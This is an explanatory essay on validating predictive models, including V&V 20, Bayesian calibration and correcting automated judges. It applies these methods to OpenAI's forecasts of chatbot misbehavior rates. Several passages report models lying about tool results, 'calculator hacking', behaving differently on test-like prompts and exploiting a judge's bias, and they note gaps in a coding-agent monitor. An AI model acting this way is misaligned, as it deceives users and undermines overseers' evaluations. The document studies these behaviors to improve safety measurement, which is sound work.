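An interval for the average does not show whether a model predicts the right amount of variation. This matters for quantities that really do vary, such as yearly rainfall or the strength of pipes from the same factory, for which a model may predict a whole distribution. Ferson, Oberkampf and Ginzburg, in *Validation of imprecise probability models*, describe a metric for this case. They plot the predicted share of values at or below each value x, which is the cumulative distribution F(x), and the measured share Sₙ(x). The area between the two curves is the size of the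 disagreement:

d = ∫ |F(x) − Sₙ(x)| dx

If a model's predictions and the measurements are equal in number, engineers can find the area by sorting both lists and averaging the gaps between values in the same position. Suppose a model predicts 90, 98, 102 and 110, and the measurements are 99, 100, 100 and 101. Both lists average 100, so comparing averages would show no error. The gaps are 9, 2, 2 and 9, so the area is 5.5, entirely because the predictions are more spread out than the measurements.

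Because a probability has no units, the area is in the units of the quantity being predicted, such as millimeters of rain. When there is one predicted value and one measured value, the area is the difference between them. These properties make the area much easier to interpret than a correlation.

The area metric is never negative, though, so it doesn't show whether a model predicts too much or too little. It also doesn't depend on which prediction belongs to which measurement. Ferson and colleagues imagine a weather model that gets the seasons backwards. Its distribution of temperatures over a year could be exactly right, giving an area of zero, even though the correlation between predicted and actual daily temperatures was close to −1. In the tenfold chatbot forecast, by contrast, the correlation was perfect but every predicted size was wrong.

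With little data, even a perfect model will have an area above zero. If a model correctly predicts a bell curve and an engineer takes a single measurement, the area will average 1.1 standard deviations.

The area also combines errors that may differ greatly in their importance for safety. Vicente Romero (2014), in *Perspectives from Applied Model Verification and Validation*, a set of training slides from Sandia National Laboratories, prefers to compare percentiles. In his case study, engineers heated steel pipes and raised the pressure inside until they burst. The lower percentile of the predicted bursting pressures was not conservative enough for the model's intended use, so weak pipes could burst at lower pressures than the model predicted. This error matters much more for preventing bursts than an error in the predictions for the strongest pipes.

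### The V&V 20 calculation

In the late 1990s the US Navy wanted to know whether it could rely on simulations of water flow to design its next ships. According to Coleman, in *An Overview of ASME V&V 20*, the research program on this question led to a method for calculating model error. That method became the basis of the *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer*, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published in 2009. Engineers know the standard as V&V 20, and ASME (2026) still lists it, under the newer name VVUQ 20.

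The calculation begins with the comparison error, which is the simulation result S minus the experimental result D:

E = S − D

E is not the model's error, because the experiment has an error too. If T is the unknown true value, then S = T + δ_S and D = T + δ_D, where each δ is an error. Subtracting makes T disappear, so E = δ_S − δ_D. The simulation's error δ_S has three parts: δ_model, from the equations themselves; δ_num, from solving them approximately; and δ_input, from inaccurate inputs such as the conductivity of a metal. Rearranging gives

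δ_model = E − (δ_num + δ_input − δ_D)

Nobody knows the errors in the brackets, but engineers can estimate how large each is likely to be. Grid refinement gives the numerical uncertainty u_num. Varying the inputs within their plausible ranges gives u_input, and an analysis of the instruments gives u_D. If these errors are independent, they combine into the validation uncertainty:

u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

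The model error then probably lies between E − u_val and E + u_val.

Suppose a simulation predicts 105 and the experiment gives 100, with uncertainties of 1 for the numerical solution, 3 for the inputs and 2 for the experiment. E is 5 and u_val is √(1 + 9 + 4), or about 3.7, so the model error is probably between 1.3 and 8.7. Engineers can also use this calculation to decide which uncertainty to reduce. Halving the input uncertainty would lower u_val to 2.7, while halving the numerical uncertainty would only lower it to 3.6.

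The chance that this interval contains the model error depends on how the errors are distributed. Freitas gives the interval only an "unspecified degree of confidence". If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance is about two in three. The worked example in ASME's standard doubles u_val to reach 95%, which here gives a range from −2.5 to 12.5. This wider range includes zero, so the model's equations might be exactly right, or they might make the result 12 too high.

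Coleman also gives rules that need no assumption about how the errors are distributed. If E is much larger than u_val, the model error is probably about as large as E. For example, if the simulation had predicted 140, E would be 40, and nearly all of it would come from the model. If E is no larger than u_val, the model error is probably no larger than the other errors combined, and the experiment cannot measure it more precisely than that.

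### Why a noisy experiment is easy to pass

Oberkampf and Trucano report that Coleman and Stern, in 1997, considered a model validated whenever E was smaller than u_val. More uncertainty in the experiment makes this criterion easier to meet by increasing u_val. The table keeps the prediction at 105 and the measurement at 100, and changes only the experiment's uncertainty.

| Experimental uncertainty u_D | u_val | Probable model error | Is E smaller than u_val? |
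|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 1.8 to 8.2 | No |
| 2 | 3.7 | 1.3 to 8.7 | No |
| 10 | 10.5 | −5.5 to 15.5 | Yes |

The model makes the same prediction each time, but it fails against the two precise experiments and passes against the noisy one. It passes only because the engineers know less about its error. A modeler who reports more uncertainty in the inputs also makes the model more likely to pass, because that uncertainty increases u_val.

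Eça, Dowding and Roache (2022), in *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard*, stress that the standard is a way to estimate a model's error, not a pass/fail test. Romero similarly warns that a model can be consistent with the data without being accurate or adequate.

The National Academies' *Model Validation and Prediction* defines validation as assessing whether the real quantity lies within some tolerance of the prediction. The model's intended use determines the tolerance. A sensible rule for deciding whether a model is good enough is to require the whole range of probable model error to fit inside the tolerance. With a tolerance of 10 either way, the model in the table passes against the two precise experiments and fails against the noisy one, which gives modelers a reason to want better measurements.

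### Blind comparison

A modeler who knows the experimental result can unintentionally steer a simulation toward it. Any simulation involves many defensible choices, such as the fineness of the grid or the value of a material property, and the modeler looks for mistakes only until the output matches the experiment. Oberkampf and Trucano note that older published experiments often left out conditions the simulation needs, so analysts filled in plausible values. When analysts already know the result, choosing those values can amount to calibrating the model to it.

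Roy and Oberkampf recommend a blind comparison, in which the experimenters give the modelers every input the simulation needs but not the measured results. OpenAI applied the same principle when it forecast chatbot misbehavior without seeing the outcomes.

Roy and Oberkampf want the experiment's results hidden from the modelers, but they otherwise want the two teams to work closely together, with the modelers simulating the experiment before it takes place. This cooperation helps because a good model can look bad when the conditions of the experiment aren't well known. In the tests on steel pipes, the engineers had to reconstruct the temperature of each pipe's surface from 23 sensors. According to Romero, errors in that reconstruction would have shifted the predicted bursting pressure by about 4% if the team hadn't corrected for them.

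Such openness is hard to get. Oberkampf and Trucano describe a long rivalry in the United States between people who simulate airflow and people who run wind tunnels, often over funding and recognition. Wind tunnel operators who compete for contracts have little reason to reveal their tunnels' weaknesses.

### Where the data end

Even a careful blind comparison measures a model's error only under the conditions of the experiment. Engineers call the tested conditions the validation domain. The application domain is the set of conditions in which they intend to use the model, and it is often larger because testing every condition would be too expensive or impossible.

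Roy and Oberkampf work through a hypothetical rocket nozzle. Engineers compare the predicted and measured thrust at five pressures between 1 and 3 megapascals, and the area metric comes out between 23 and 28.8 newtons. They want to use the model at 6 megapascals, where they have no data. A straight line through the five errors is

error = 20.28 + 2.56 × pressure

which gives 35.6 newtons at 6 megapascals. Five points don't determine a line very precisely, and the uncertainty grows with distance from the data, so Roy and Oberkampf add a margin of 9.7 newtons. The allowance for model error is then 45.3 newtons, over one and a half times the largest error in the tests.

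Suppose the nozzle must produce at least 2,600 newtons. Once Roy and Oberkampf allow for model error and numerical error, they can say only that the probability of falling short is between 0 and 22%. That range may be too wide for a designer, who could then pay for a test nearer to 6 megapascals.

The margin of 9.7 newtons covers scatter around the line, but not the possibility that the line bends. If the flow starts to behave differently at 4 megapascals, none of the five tests will show it. Engineers who extrapolate rely on their physical understanding to rule out such a change.

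Some systems, such as a failing nuclear containment building, are too dangerous or expensive to test whole. Oberkampf and Trucano recommend testing complex systems in layers, from the complete system down to subsystems, simplified versions of those, and single physical effects. In their example, a very fast cruise missile, the bottom layer includes the flow of air over simple shapes. Measurements are most precise at the bottom and least precise at the top. Oberkampf and Trucano concede that the approach loses some of its value when the parts interact strongly, because a model that is right about each part can still be wrong about the whole.

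### What carries over to AI evaluation

The V&V 20 calculation can be adapted to an AI evaluation fairly directly. S becomes the rate of misbehavior that the evaluation predicts, and D the rate that someone later counts in use. The model error becomes the part of the miss that comes from the evaluation's own assumptions, for example that people will use the chatbot much as the test did. The other terms have rough counterparts too:

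| Term in V&V 20 | Counterpart in an AI evaluation | How to estimate or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical uncertainty, u_num | Sampling noise in the test | Run more test conversations |
| Input uncertainty, u_input | Prompts, tools and settings that differ from those in use | Rerun the test with other plausible setups |
| Experimental uncertainty, u_D | Sampling noise and grader error in the count from use | Inspect more responses and have people recheck some grades |

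Rates are better compared by ratio than by difference, so it makes sense to use logarithms, with E = ln(S / D) and each uncertainty a relative one. Suppose a test finds 36 cases in 100,000 responses, and 100,000 responses from real use contain 16. The predicted rate was 2.25 times the measured rate. The relative uncertainty of a count is about one divided by its square root, which gives 17% for the test and 25% for real use. If rerunning the test with other setups changes the rate by about 30%, u_val is √(0.17² + 0.25² + 0.30²), or about 0.42. The evaluation's assumptions then probably make its predictions too high by a factor between 1.5 and 3.4. The 95% range runs from 0.96 to 5.3, which includes 1, so noise and setup alone might explain even an error of more than twofold.

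This example leaves out grader error. If the same grader scores both settings, its errors partly cancel in the ratio, so adding them as if they were independent would make u_val too large. Coleman describes a similar case in V&V 20, where engineers calibrate two temperature sensors against the same standard. A grader's errors, however, cancel only if it misses the same share of cases in both settings.

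Engineers verify a program by running it on a problem with a known answer. An evaluator can also verify a grader this way, by inserting responses that definitely contain the misbehavior and checking that the grader flags them.

The laws of conservation of mass, momentum and energy hold in a nozzle at 6 megapascals as they do at 3, so engineers have some reason to trust a model beyond the range of their data. No comparable law connects a chatbot's behavior in a test to its behavior with users. Unlike a nozzle, a chatbot may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test.

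AI systems also change much faster than most of what engineers simulate. Freitas distinguishes a general set of equations from a specific model with all its inputs filled in. Changing the inputs creates a new specific model with its own error, and only a collection of successful checks on specific models supports the general equations. By the same reasoning, a good forecast for one chatbot supports the evaluation method mainly for that chatbot, with the tools and users it had. Supporting the method in general requires good forecasts for many releases, and a developer that releases a new system every few months can compare forecasts with outcomes for only a few releases a year.

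People usually most want to know about the next, more capable system, which almost by definition lies outside the validation domain. An evaluator could fit a line to the errors for past systems and add a margin, as Roy and Oberkampf do for the nozzle. That margin would be a minimum, because it is large enough only if the next system departs from the trend no more than the earlier ones did.

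## Correcting a biased estimate with measured data

A margin for error makes a model safer to use but doesn't remove its bias. Dividing every prediction by the same factor removes the bias only if every prediction is off by that factor, so engineers and AI evaluators often need more flexible corrections. The experience of the people who have made such corrections longest helps show when they will fail.

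### Calibrating an instrument

Suppose a technician puts reference weights of 0, 50 and 100 kilograms on a scale, and it reads 0.2, 51.2 and 102.2. The readings lie on a straight line, the scale's calibration curve:

reading = 0.2 + 1.02 × true weight

To correct a later reading, the technician subtracts 0.2 and divides by 1.02, so a reading of 71.6 means a true weight of 70 kilograms. The technician can't rely on the curve above 100 kilograms, because a spring that stretches evenly up to that weight may not do so at 150.

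The reference weights also have errors. A chain of comparisons links them to a national standard, and the scale is traceable to that standard if every comparison has a stated uncertainty. Uncertainties of 1, 3 and 10 grams combine as they do in V&V 20, into √(1 + 9 + 100), or about 10.5 grams, and almost all of that comes from the 10-gram comparison.

Springs weaken and electronics age, so a calibration goes out of date. If a scale's error grows by 0.1 kilograms a month and its owner can tolerate 0.5, the owner has to recalibrate at least every five months. Laboratories often don't know the drift in advance, so they record an instrument's error at each recalibration before adjusting it. If the error is small every time, they can wait longer between recalibrations. If it is too large, they shorten the interval and reconsider every measurement since the last good calibration, because they don't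 know when the error became too large.

### Reference standards for AI evaluations

A careful expert's grade of a response is the closest thing to a known correct value for checking an automated judge's grade of the same response. An evaluator can collect expert grades before a model is released. But experts disagree with each other, and correcting the judge with their grades can only make it agree with them, so the corrected estimate still leaves out any violations the experts miss.

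Testing the judge on responses with deliberately inserted violations avoids this problem. But the test only covers violations somebody thought of, and those may be easier to spot than real ones.

Counts from real use are the best standard for an evaluation as a whole, because they measure the quantity that the developer wants to predict. OpenAI used such counts to fit a line relating earlier models' test scores to their rates in use. The counts are available only after release, and an automated judge usually does the counting. When it does, the evaluation has to be compared with the judge's count and the judge with experts, and the second comparison may well be the cruder one.

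### Kennedy and O'Hagan's model

A scale's calibration curve has a simple shape. A computer simulation can be wrong in more complicated ways, and it often contains parameters whose values nobody knows. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, proposed a statistical model that handles both problems at once. Vaidyanathan, in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, a set of slides about their paper, gives equations that combine into

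observation = ρ · η(x, θ) + δ(x) + e

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the set of conditions that the experimenter chooses or records, such as the height from which a ball falls.
- η is the simulator, the program that turns conditions and parameters into a prediction.
- θ is the set of unknown parameters, such as the strength of gravity, which keep the same value in every experiment.
- ρ is a scale factor that multiplies every prediction by the same amount. Some later accounts, such as the textbook chapter *Calibration and Sensitivity*, leave it out.
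- δ(x) is the model discrepancy, the error that remains at the best parameter values. It can differ from one condition to another.
- e is measurement noise, which is independent from one measurement to the next.

Nobody knows the shape of δ(x) in advance, so Kennedy and O'Hagan treat it as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves. Smooth curves get higher probability than jagged ones, and each measurement narrows the range of plausible values near it. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (Li and Xiong, 2022) reports that scientists have used the approach in fields from spot welding to climate prediction.

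*Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends including a discrepancy term when the differences between the data and the fitted model form a smooth pattern. Noise alone would scatter the differences at random. A long run of underpredictions followed by a long run of overpredictions suggests that the model has the wrong shape.

The difficulty is that θ and δ can stand in for each other. Whatever value of θ an analyst picks, the discrepancy curve

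δ(x) = reality(x) − ρ · η(x, θ)

makes the model match reality exactly. Even unlimited data would pin down only the sum, and statisticians call a model like this unidentifiable.

More than one explanation can fit the measured rate at which a chatbot gives dangerous advice. Suppose a test shows that it does so in 2% of the conversations in which a user tries to trick it. After release, its developer counts 40 cases per 100,000 conversations. If tricks are the only cause, 2% of conversations must contain one, since 2% of 2% is 40 per 100,000. But perhaps only 1% of conversations contain a trick, which accounts for 20 cases, and ordinary conversations that the test left out account for the other 20. If the developer then makes tricks half as likely to work, the rate falls to 20 per 100,000 under the first explanation but only to 30 under the second. To find out which explanation is right before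 making that change, the developer needs other evidence, such as a count of the conversations that contain tricks.

### The simple machine

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, study the problem with an imaginary machine that turns effort x into work. The simulator is work = βx, where β is the machine's efficiency without friction. The true value of β is 0.65. In reality friction takes a growing share as the effort increases, so the machine actually does

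work = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

At an effort of 4 this is 2.17 units of work, while a frictionless machine would do 2.6.

In *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, a set of slides on the same machine, O'Hagan (2015) fits β to noisy data without a discrepancy term. The table gives his estimates, with standard errors in brackets.

| Number of measurements | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
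|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

For efforts from 0.1 to 4, the interval of two standard errors on either side of the estimate runs from 0.504 to 0.620 with 11 measurements and from 0.547 to 0.595 with 91. More data narrows the interval around the wrong value, and with 91 measurements the estimate is more than six standard errors from the true value. For efforts from 0.1 to 2, the estimate from 31 measurements is almost exactly right by luck, and the estimate from 91 is less accurate.

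A standard error describes how much an estimate would vary if someone repeated the experiment. It doesn't cover the error from using a straight line for a machine with friction. The table does show a sign of that error, because the machine has only one β, yet the best-fitting value falls from 0.605 at low efforts to 0.529 at high ones. Refitting a correction on separate parts of the data is a simple way to look for discrepancy, and an AI evaluator could do this by fitting the correction separately to common and rare kinds of misbehavior.

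Between efforts of 0.1 and 4, the line with a slope of 0.565 is never off by more than 0.1. O'Hagan's standard errors imply that single measurements scatter by roughly 0.25, so the fit would look excellent on a graph. At an effort of 20, though, the line predicts 11.3 units of work and the machine does 6.5. Using the true β would give a worse prediction, 13, because the model would still leave out friction.

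Adding a Gaussian process for the discrepancy solves part of the problem. O'Hagan finds that predictions at an effort of 1.5 become accurate and improve with more data. The range of plausible values for β becomes much wider and no longer narrows around a wrong value, but it still doesn't include 0.65. More measurements at efforts between 0 and 4 don't improve predictions at an effort of 6. Far from the data, the Gaussian process provides no information about the discrepancy, so the prediction comes from the fitted simulator alone.

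The estimate misses β even with the extra term because the data cannot separate β from the discrepancy, so the result depends on what the analyst assumes about the discrepancy's shape. *General Bayesian L^{2} calibration of mathematical models* (2021) notes more generally that Kennedy and O'Hagan's approach gives a parameter estimate that depends on the analyst's choice of Gaussian process.

Better assumptions about the discrepancy therefore help. The machine loses nothing to friction when idle and more as it works harder, so O'Hagan requires the discrepancy to start flat at zero and then fall. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recover the true β only with realistic assumptions like these. *The ball-drop model* reaches a similar conclusion about estimating gravity from a falling ball.

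Li and Xiong's method avoids Gaussian-process priors, but it also needs outside information, because the analyst has to supply the average discrepancy between the simulator and reality. In their test case, reality is 3x + sin(2πx) for x between 0 and 1, and the simulator is θx. Ordinary least squares with unlimited, evenly spread data would give a θ of about 2.52, while their method gives 2.997 on average with 31 measurements. The method assumes an average discrepancy of zero by default, which happens to be exactly right for this sine wave.

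### Predicting beyond the data

O'Hagan's other example shows more clearly how badly a well-fitted model can extrapolate. An object heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. Its true temperature peaks at 12.2 at time 2.24. The simulator uses the wrong cooling law, and O'Hagan fits it to 91 measurements at a time.

The simulator predicts a peak of 19.4, with a standard error of 1.55, when fitted to data from times 0.1 to 1. With data up to time 2, just before the real peak, it predicts 14.8, with a standard error of 0.38. The second prediction is closer, but its standard error is more misleading because the prediction is off by almost seven standard errors, compared with under five for the first. The prediction comes within 3% of the real peak only when the data run to time 4, well past the peak. Those data also give the worst estimate of the object's initial heating rate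 (12.8, when the true value is 10), because the heating parameter compensates for the wrong law of cooling.

A good fit therefore supports predictions only within the tested conditions, and it isn't always obvious where those end. The National Academies discuss a model of falling objects that engineers have tested with basketballs, baseballs and bowling balls from heights of up to 60 meters. A cautious engineer would trust the model only for those balls and heights, while a bolder one might also trust it for a softball dropped from 40 meters, since a softball's size and density lie between those of the tested balls, although its surface is different. For chatbots, it isn't clear which properties would place a new chatbot between two old ones.

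Unlike physical parameters such as β, tuning parameters have no true value and exist only to improve the fit. Nearly all the corrections that AI evaluators use are tuning parameters. This is not a problem within the range of the data, but it leaves little reason to trust the corrections outside that range.

### Correcting an automated judge

An automated judge can grade thousands of responses cheaply, and people can grade a few hundred more reliably. Platt scaling uses the human labels to correct each of the judge's scores. Suppose the judge gives every response a probability m of breaking a rule. The corrected probability p comes from

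log(p / (1 − p)) = a · log(m / (1 − m)) + b

where the evaluator picks the a and b that make the human labels most probable. A negative b lowers every probability, and an a between 0 and 1 makes confident scores more moderate. With a = 0.5 and b = −1, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.52 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.27. As long as a is positive, the ranking stays the same.

Van der Laan and van der Laan (2026), in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*, used labeled data to correct predictions from ArmoRM, a model that scores answers. Each test item paired a right and a wrong answer to a competition mathematics problem, and the task was to predict whether the first answer was right. Platt scaling fitted on 100 labels cut the mean squared error on the other items from 0.468 to 0.202.

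The raw scores did much worse than always answering "50%", which requires no judge and would have scored 0.25. But they ranked the items well: the share of correct answers rose from 8% in the lowest of twelve score groups to 92% in the highest. Correcting the scores with the 100 labels gave moderately good probabilities, though for only one judge and one benchmark.

Often an evaluator needs only the overall rate. Prediction-powered inference estimates it as

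rate = judge's mean on the unlabeled items + mean of (human label − judge's score) on the labeled items

Suppose a judge flags violations in 8% of 10,000 chatbot responses. People label 500 other responses, drawn at random from the same traffic, and find violations in 30 (6%), while the judge flags 45 (9%). The judge's rate is 3 points too high on the labeled sample, so the corrected estimate is 8% − 3% = 5%. This is lower than the 6% from the human labels alone because the judge flagged a larger share of the labeled responses (9%) than of the other 10,000 (8%), which suggests that the labeled sample happened to contain unusually many violations.

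If 28 of the judge's 45 flags were right, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.9 points, compared with 1.06 for the human labels alone. Matching that precision without the judge would take about 690 human labels. An older estimator, augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW), averages the judge's scores over all 10,500 responses instead of only the unlabeled ones. Here it gives nearly the same estimate, 5.05%.

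The method gives the right answer on average even if the judge is bad, but a bad judge can make a single estimate very imprecise. Van der Laan and van der Laan used several judges to estimate how often people prefer one chatbot's responses to another's. With 100 labels, the estimate from the labels alone had a mean squared error of 0.0014, a typical error of under 4 percentage points. Adding the judges' raw scores through prediction-powered inference raised the mean squared error to 0.495, a typical error of 70 points. Errors that large are possible only because some judges' scores fall far outside the range from 0 to 1.

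Fitting a straight line from the judges' scores to the labels before averaging stopped the scores from making the estimate worse, but the benefit was small. Mean squared error was about 2.5% lower on human preferences and 10% lower on correctness than with the labels alone. With 100 labels, a 10% reduction is equivalent to adding about 11 labels, so the judges saved very little human work on these tasks.

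Small samples also make the stated uncertainty too small. In simulations with 400 labels, 95% intervals contained the true rate 91% to 93% of the time. With 20 labels and a more flexible correction, they contained it 81% to 87% of the time. Even 500 labels can be useless for rare misbehavior, because a random sample of that size will usually contain no cases if the rate is 35 per 100,000.

### When a correction stops holding

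All of this assumes that people label a random sample of the responses whose rate the evaluator wants to estimate. Labels on responses from last year's chatbot don't meet that condition if the evaluator is estimating a rate for this year's chatbot.

Suppose a judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses. If the old chatbot breaks the rules 5% of the time, the judge flags 6.4% of its responses, so the correction is to subtract 1.4 points. The new chatbot breaks the rules only 1% of the time, and the judge flags 2.9% of its responses. Subtracting 1.4 points gives 1.5%, which is 50% above the true rate. Multiplying by 5 / 6.4 instead gives 2.3%, which is even further off. Both corrections overestimate the rate because false alarms make up a larger share of the judge's flags for the new chatbot, even though the judge's error rates haven't changed.

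An evaluator who knows both of the judge's error rates can do better:

true rate = (flagged rate − 2%) / (90% − 2%)

This gives 1%, the true rate. The formula works only if the new chatbot's violations are as easy to spot as the old one's. If they are subtler and the judge catches only 45% of them, the formula gives 0.5%, half the true rate.

New users can cause the same problem even if the chatbot hasn't changed. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses in English and 10% in another language. If that language's share of conversations grows from 5% to 30%, false alarms rise from about 1.5% to 3.7% of harmless responses, and the chatbot appears to have become worse. Knowing the judge's error rates for each language would let the evaluator adjust for the new mix.

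A new judge needs a new correction. This is the easiest change to handle because the evaluator can run the new judge on responses that people have already labeled. The danger is that a company updates the judge's underlying model and the evaluator doesn't notice. If the human graders or their instructions change, the reference standard changes, and the old labels may no longer be usable.

A judge's bias is hardest to correct when a chatbot's answers are optimized against the judge's scores. Suppose a chatbot writes 20 answers to each question and the judge picks the one it scores highest. Let each score be the answer's true quality plus an independent error, with both following bell curves of the same width. The judge's average error over all answers is zero, so a random labeled sample would show nothing to correct. But the chosen answers score high partly because they are good and partly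 because the judge overrates them, on average by 1.3 standard deviations of its error. Training a chatbot to raise the judge's scores can have the same effect, which may get worse as training continues. The developer then has to base the correction on labels for the optimized chatbot's own answers and keep those labels out of the training.

New releases matter more than elapsed time in deciding when to recalibrate. An evaluator can label a small random sample of each new chatbot's responses and test the old correction on it before fitting a new one. Over several releases, the errors will show how long a correction tends to stay accurate. If the correction is based on rates in real use, the developer can run this test only after people have started using the new chatbot.

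## Predicted and observed rates of chatbot misbehavior

Checking a predicted rate of misbehavior against real use requires records of real conversations, which usually only a chatbot's developer has. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations. They predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways, then counted how often it did. They also reconstructed similar forecasts for the earlier releases GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

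### How deployment simulation works

Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. The researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in a setting that imitates the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehavior.
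4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix a written grading instruction for each kind, and have an automated grader count the cases. The share of replies with a given misbehavior is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader counts the cases in real conversations with the new model.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 for a poem, disliked it and asked for another. In the simulation, GPT-5.4 is given both requests and GPT-5.2's poem, and writes the second poem. The simulation stops there, so it can't show how users would react to the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but the forecasts didn't improve noticeably.

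The last step allows tests of rate calibration, directional accuracy and taxonomy coverage. Directional accuracy is how often the simulation correctly predicted a rise or a fall. The taxonomy coverage test checks whether the new model misbehaved in an important way that was missing from the list.

About 700,000 of the conversations were with GPT-5.4, from March 12 to 26, 2026. The rest were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, about 200,000 each, going back to August 2025. All four are "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning (the chain of thought) before they answer. Eleven of the 20 types of misbehavior concern content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern deception, such as lying about what a tool returned. The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, and for these nine types it also read the chain of thought.

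### Scoring a predicted rate

Williams and colleagues describe most of their results with multiplicative error. They add half a case to every count to keep the ratio finite, a method known as Jeffreys smoothing. Zero cases in 200,000 responses become 0.25 per 100,000 and four cases become 2.25, so predicting zero when the outcome is four gives an error of 9x. Adding a whole case, another common method, would give 5x. The choice of smoothing matters a lot with counts this small but hardly at all with hundreds of cases.

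For their statistical tests they use the binomial negative log-likelihood. If p is the predicted rate and K of N responses contain the misbehavior, then

loss = −[K · ln(p) + (N − K) · ln(1 − p)]

The loss increases with how surprising the observed count would be if the forecast were exactly right. If 10 of 100,000 responses contain a misbehavior, a forecast of 10 per 100,000 has a loss of 102.1, the lowest possible. A forecast of 5 has a loss of 104.0, and a forecast of 20 has a loss of 105.2. A forecaster therefore minimizes her expected loss by stating the rate she believes.

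The two scores can give different results. Predicting 5 when the outcome is 10 and predicting 150 when it is 300 are both off by a factor of 2, but the second adds 30 times as much loss, so an average of the losses depends mostly on the common types of misbehavior. Overestimating by a given factor also adds more loss than underestimating by that factor, and a safety team would usually want the opposite.

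### The results

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two other prediction methods. The "no change" baseline copies the previous model's observed rates. The other method uses OpenAI's set of challenging prompts, on which earlier models misbehaved. These prompts cover only nine of the content types, and the researchers converted the scores on them to rates with the logarithmic line fit.

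| Measure | Deployment simulation | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Direction, changes of at least 1.5x | 12 of 13 right | Challenging prompts: 7 of 13 |
| Direction, all changes in the same nine types | 20 of 27 right | Challenging prompts: 16 of 27 |
| Correlation of log rates, 60 forecasts | 0.91 | Not reported |
| Median error | 1.5x | Not reported |
| Mean error | 1.75x | Public conversations: 2.44x |
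| Lower loss for GPT-5.4 than challenging prompts | 6 of 9 types | p = 0.047 |
| Lower loss for GPT-5.4 than "no change" | 11 of 20 types | p = 0.66 |
| Error on calculator hacking, GPT-5.4 | 21x | "No change": 3.2x |

The median comes from the summary that OpenAI published with the paper, and the mean from the paper itself. The mean is presumably geometric, which gives a single huge error less weight. The ordinary average for GPT-5.4 alone is 2.6x, because of calculator hacking.

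The p-values come from a sign-flip test. For each type of misbehavior, the researchers subtract the rival's loss from the simulation's, and they flip the signs of these differences in every possible combination. The p-value is the share of combinations that favor the simulation at least as much as the real result does. When the rival is "no change", the p-value is about two thirds, so the data don't support the study's primary hypothesis that the simulation is better.

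The simulation also came close in predicting one large increase. GPT-5.2 had lied about tools in 65 of every 100,000 responses. The simulation forecast that this rate would roughly triple to 198.2 for GPT-5.4, and the observed rate was 206.8.

An audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehavior to add to the taxonomy. To judge how informative such a result would be, Williams and colleagues had calculated beforehand that a behavior with a true rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were ten such behaviors, the chance that at least one would appear fewer than ten times is at most 5%.

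This reasoning assumes that the audit detects anything that appears at least ten times, and there is little evidence for this. The audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared, but the behavior was common in that model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. In a test of a related monitor for coding agents, OpenAI removed the description of one kind of misbehavior at a time from the monitor's instructions. The monitor then rated fewer than half of the severe cases as severe, although it still rated 95% of them at the next level down or higher.

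### Why "no change" did about as well

Forecasts can reach a correlation of 0.91 and still not beat a prediction of "no change" because the observed rates vary so widely, from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4. On the published GPT-5.4 rates, the logarithms of the forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the outcomes, compared with about 0.87 for the logarithms of GPT-5.2's old rates. The median error is about 1.5x for both.

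The directional result is better evidence for the simulation, which correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes, compared with 7 for the challenging prompts. That comparison overstates the simulation's advantage, because three of the prompts' six misses concern extremism, where every model scored 0% unsafe and the prompts therefore predicted no direction. On the other ten large changes, the simulation was right nine times and the prompts seven times. On changes smaller than 1.5x, the prompts did slightly better, with 9 of 14 correct compared with 8 for the simulation. Only four of the 13 large changes come from the blinded GPT-5.4 forecast, although a forum post about the study by Williams and colleagues attributes the whole result to GPT-5.4.

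Directions are also easier to predict than rates because they come from comparing two simulated rates, so a bias that affects both similarly partly cancels out. For hate speech, Williams and colleagues simulated rates of 14.3 for GPT-5.2 and 25.1 for GPT-5.4, while the real rates were 17.8 and 39.0. Both simulated rates were too low, but the bias was similar enough that they still correctly predicted an increase.

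Williams and colleagues stress that the simulation beat a prediction of "no change" on 8 of the 11 types of misbehavior whose rates changed by at least 1.5x. These types matter most, but choosing them after the fact favors the simulation, because "no change" is by definition off by at least 1.5x on every one. On the other nine types, the simulation beat "no change" only three times.

Before release, a developer can compare the forecasts only with the old rates. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from the last observed rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The rate moved in the predicted direction in five of those cases, and the forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in four. A developer would therefore have had little reason to trust a forecast of a large change over the old rate.

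The simulation's advantage seems to depend on the release. The next table gives the geometric mean error on the nine content types, calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Deployment simulation | "No change" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.4x | 2.4x |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1x | 1.5x |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5x | 1.6x |

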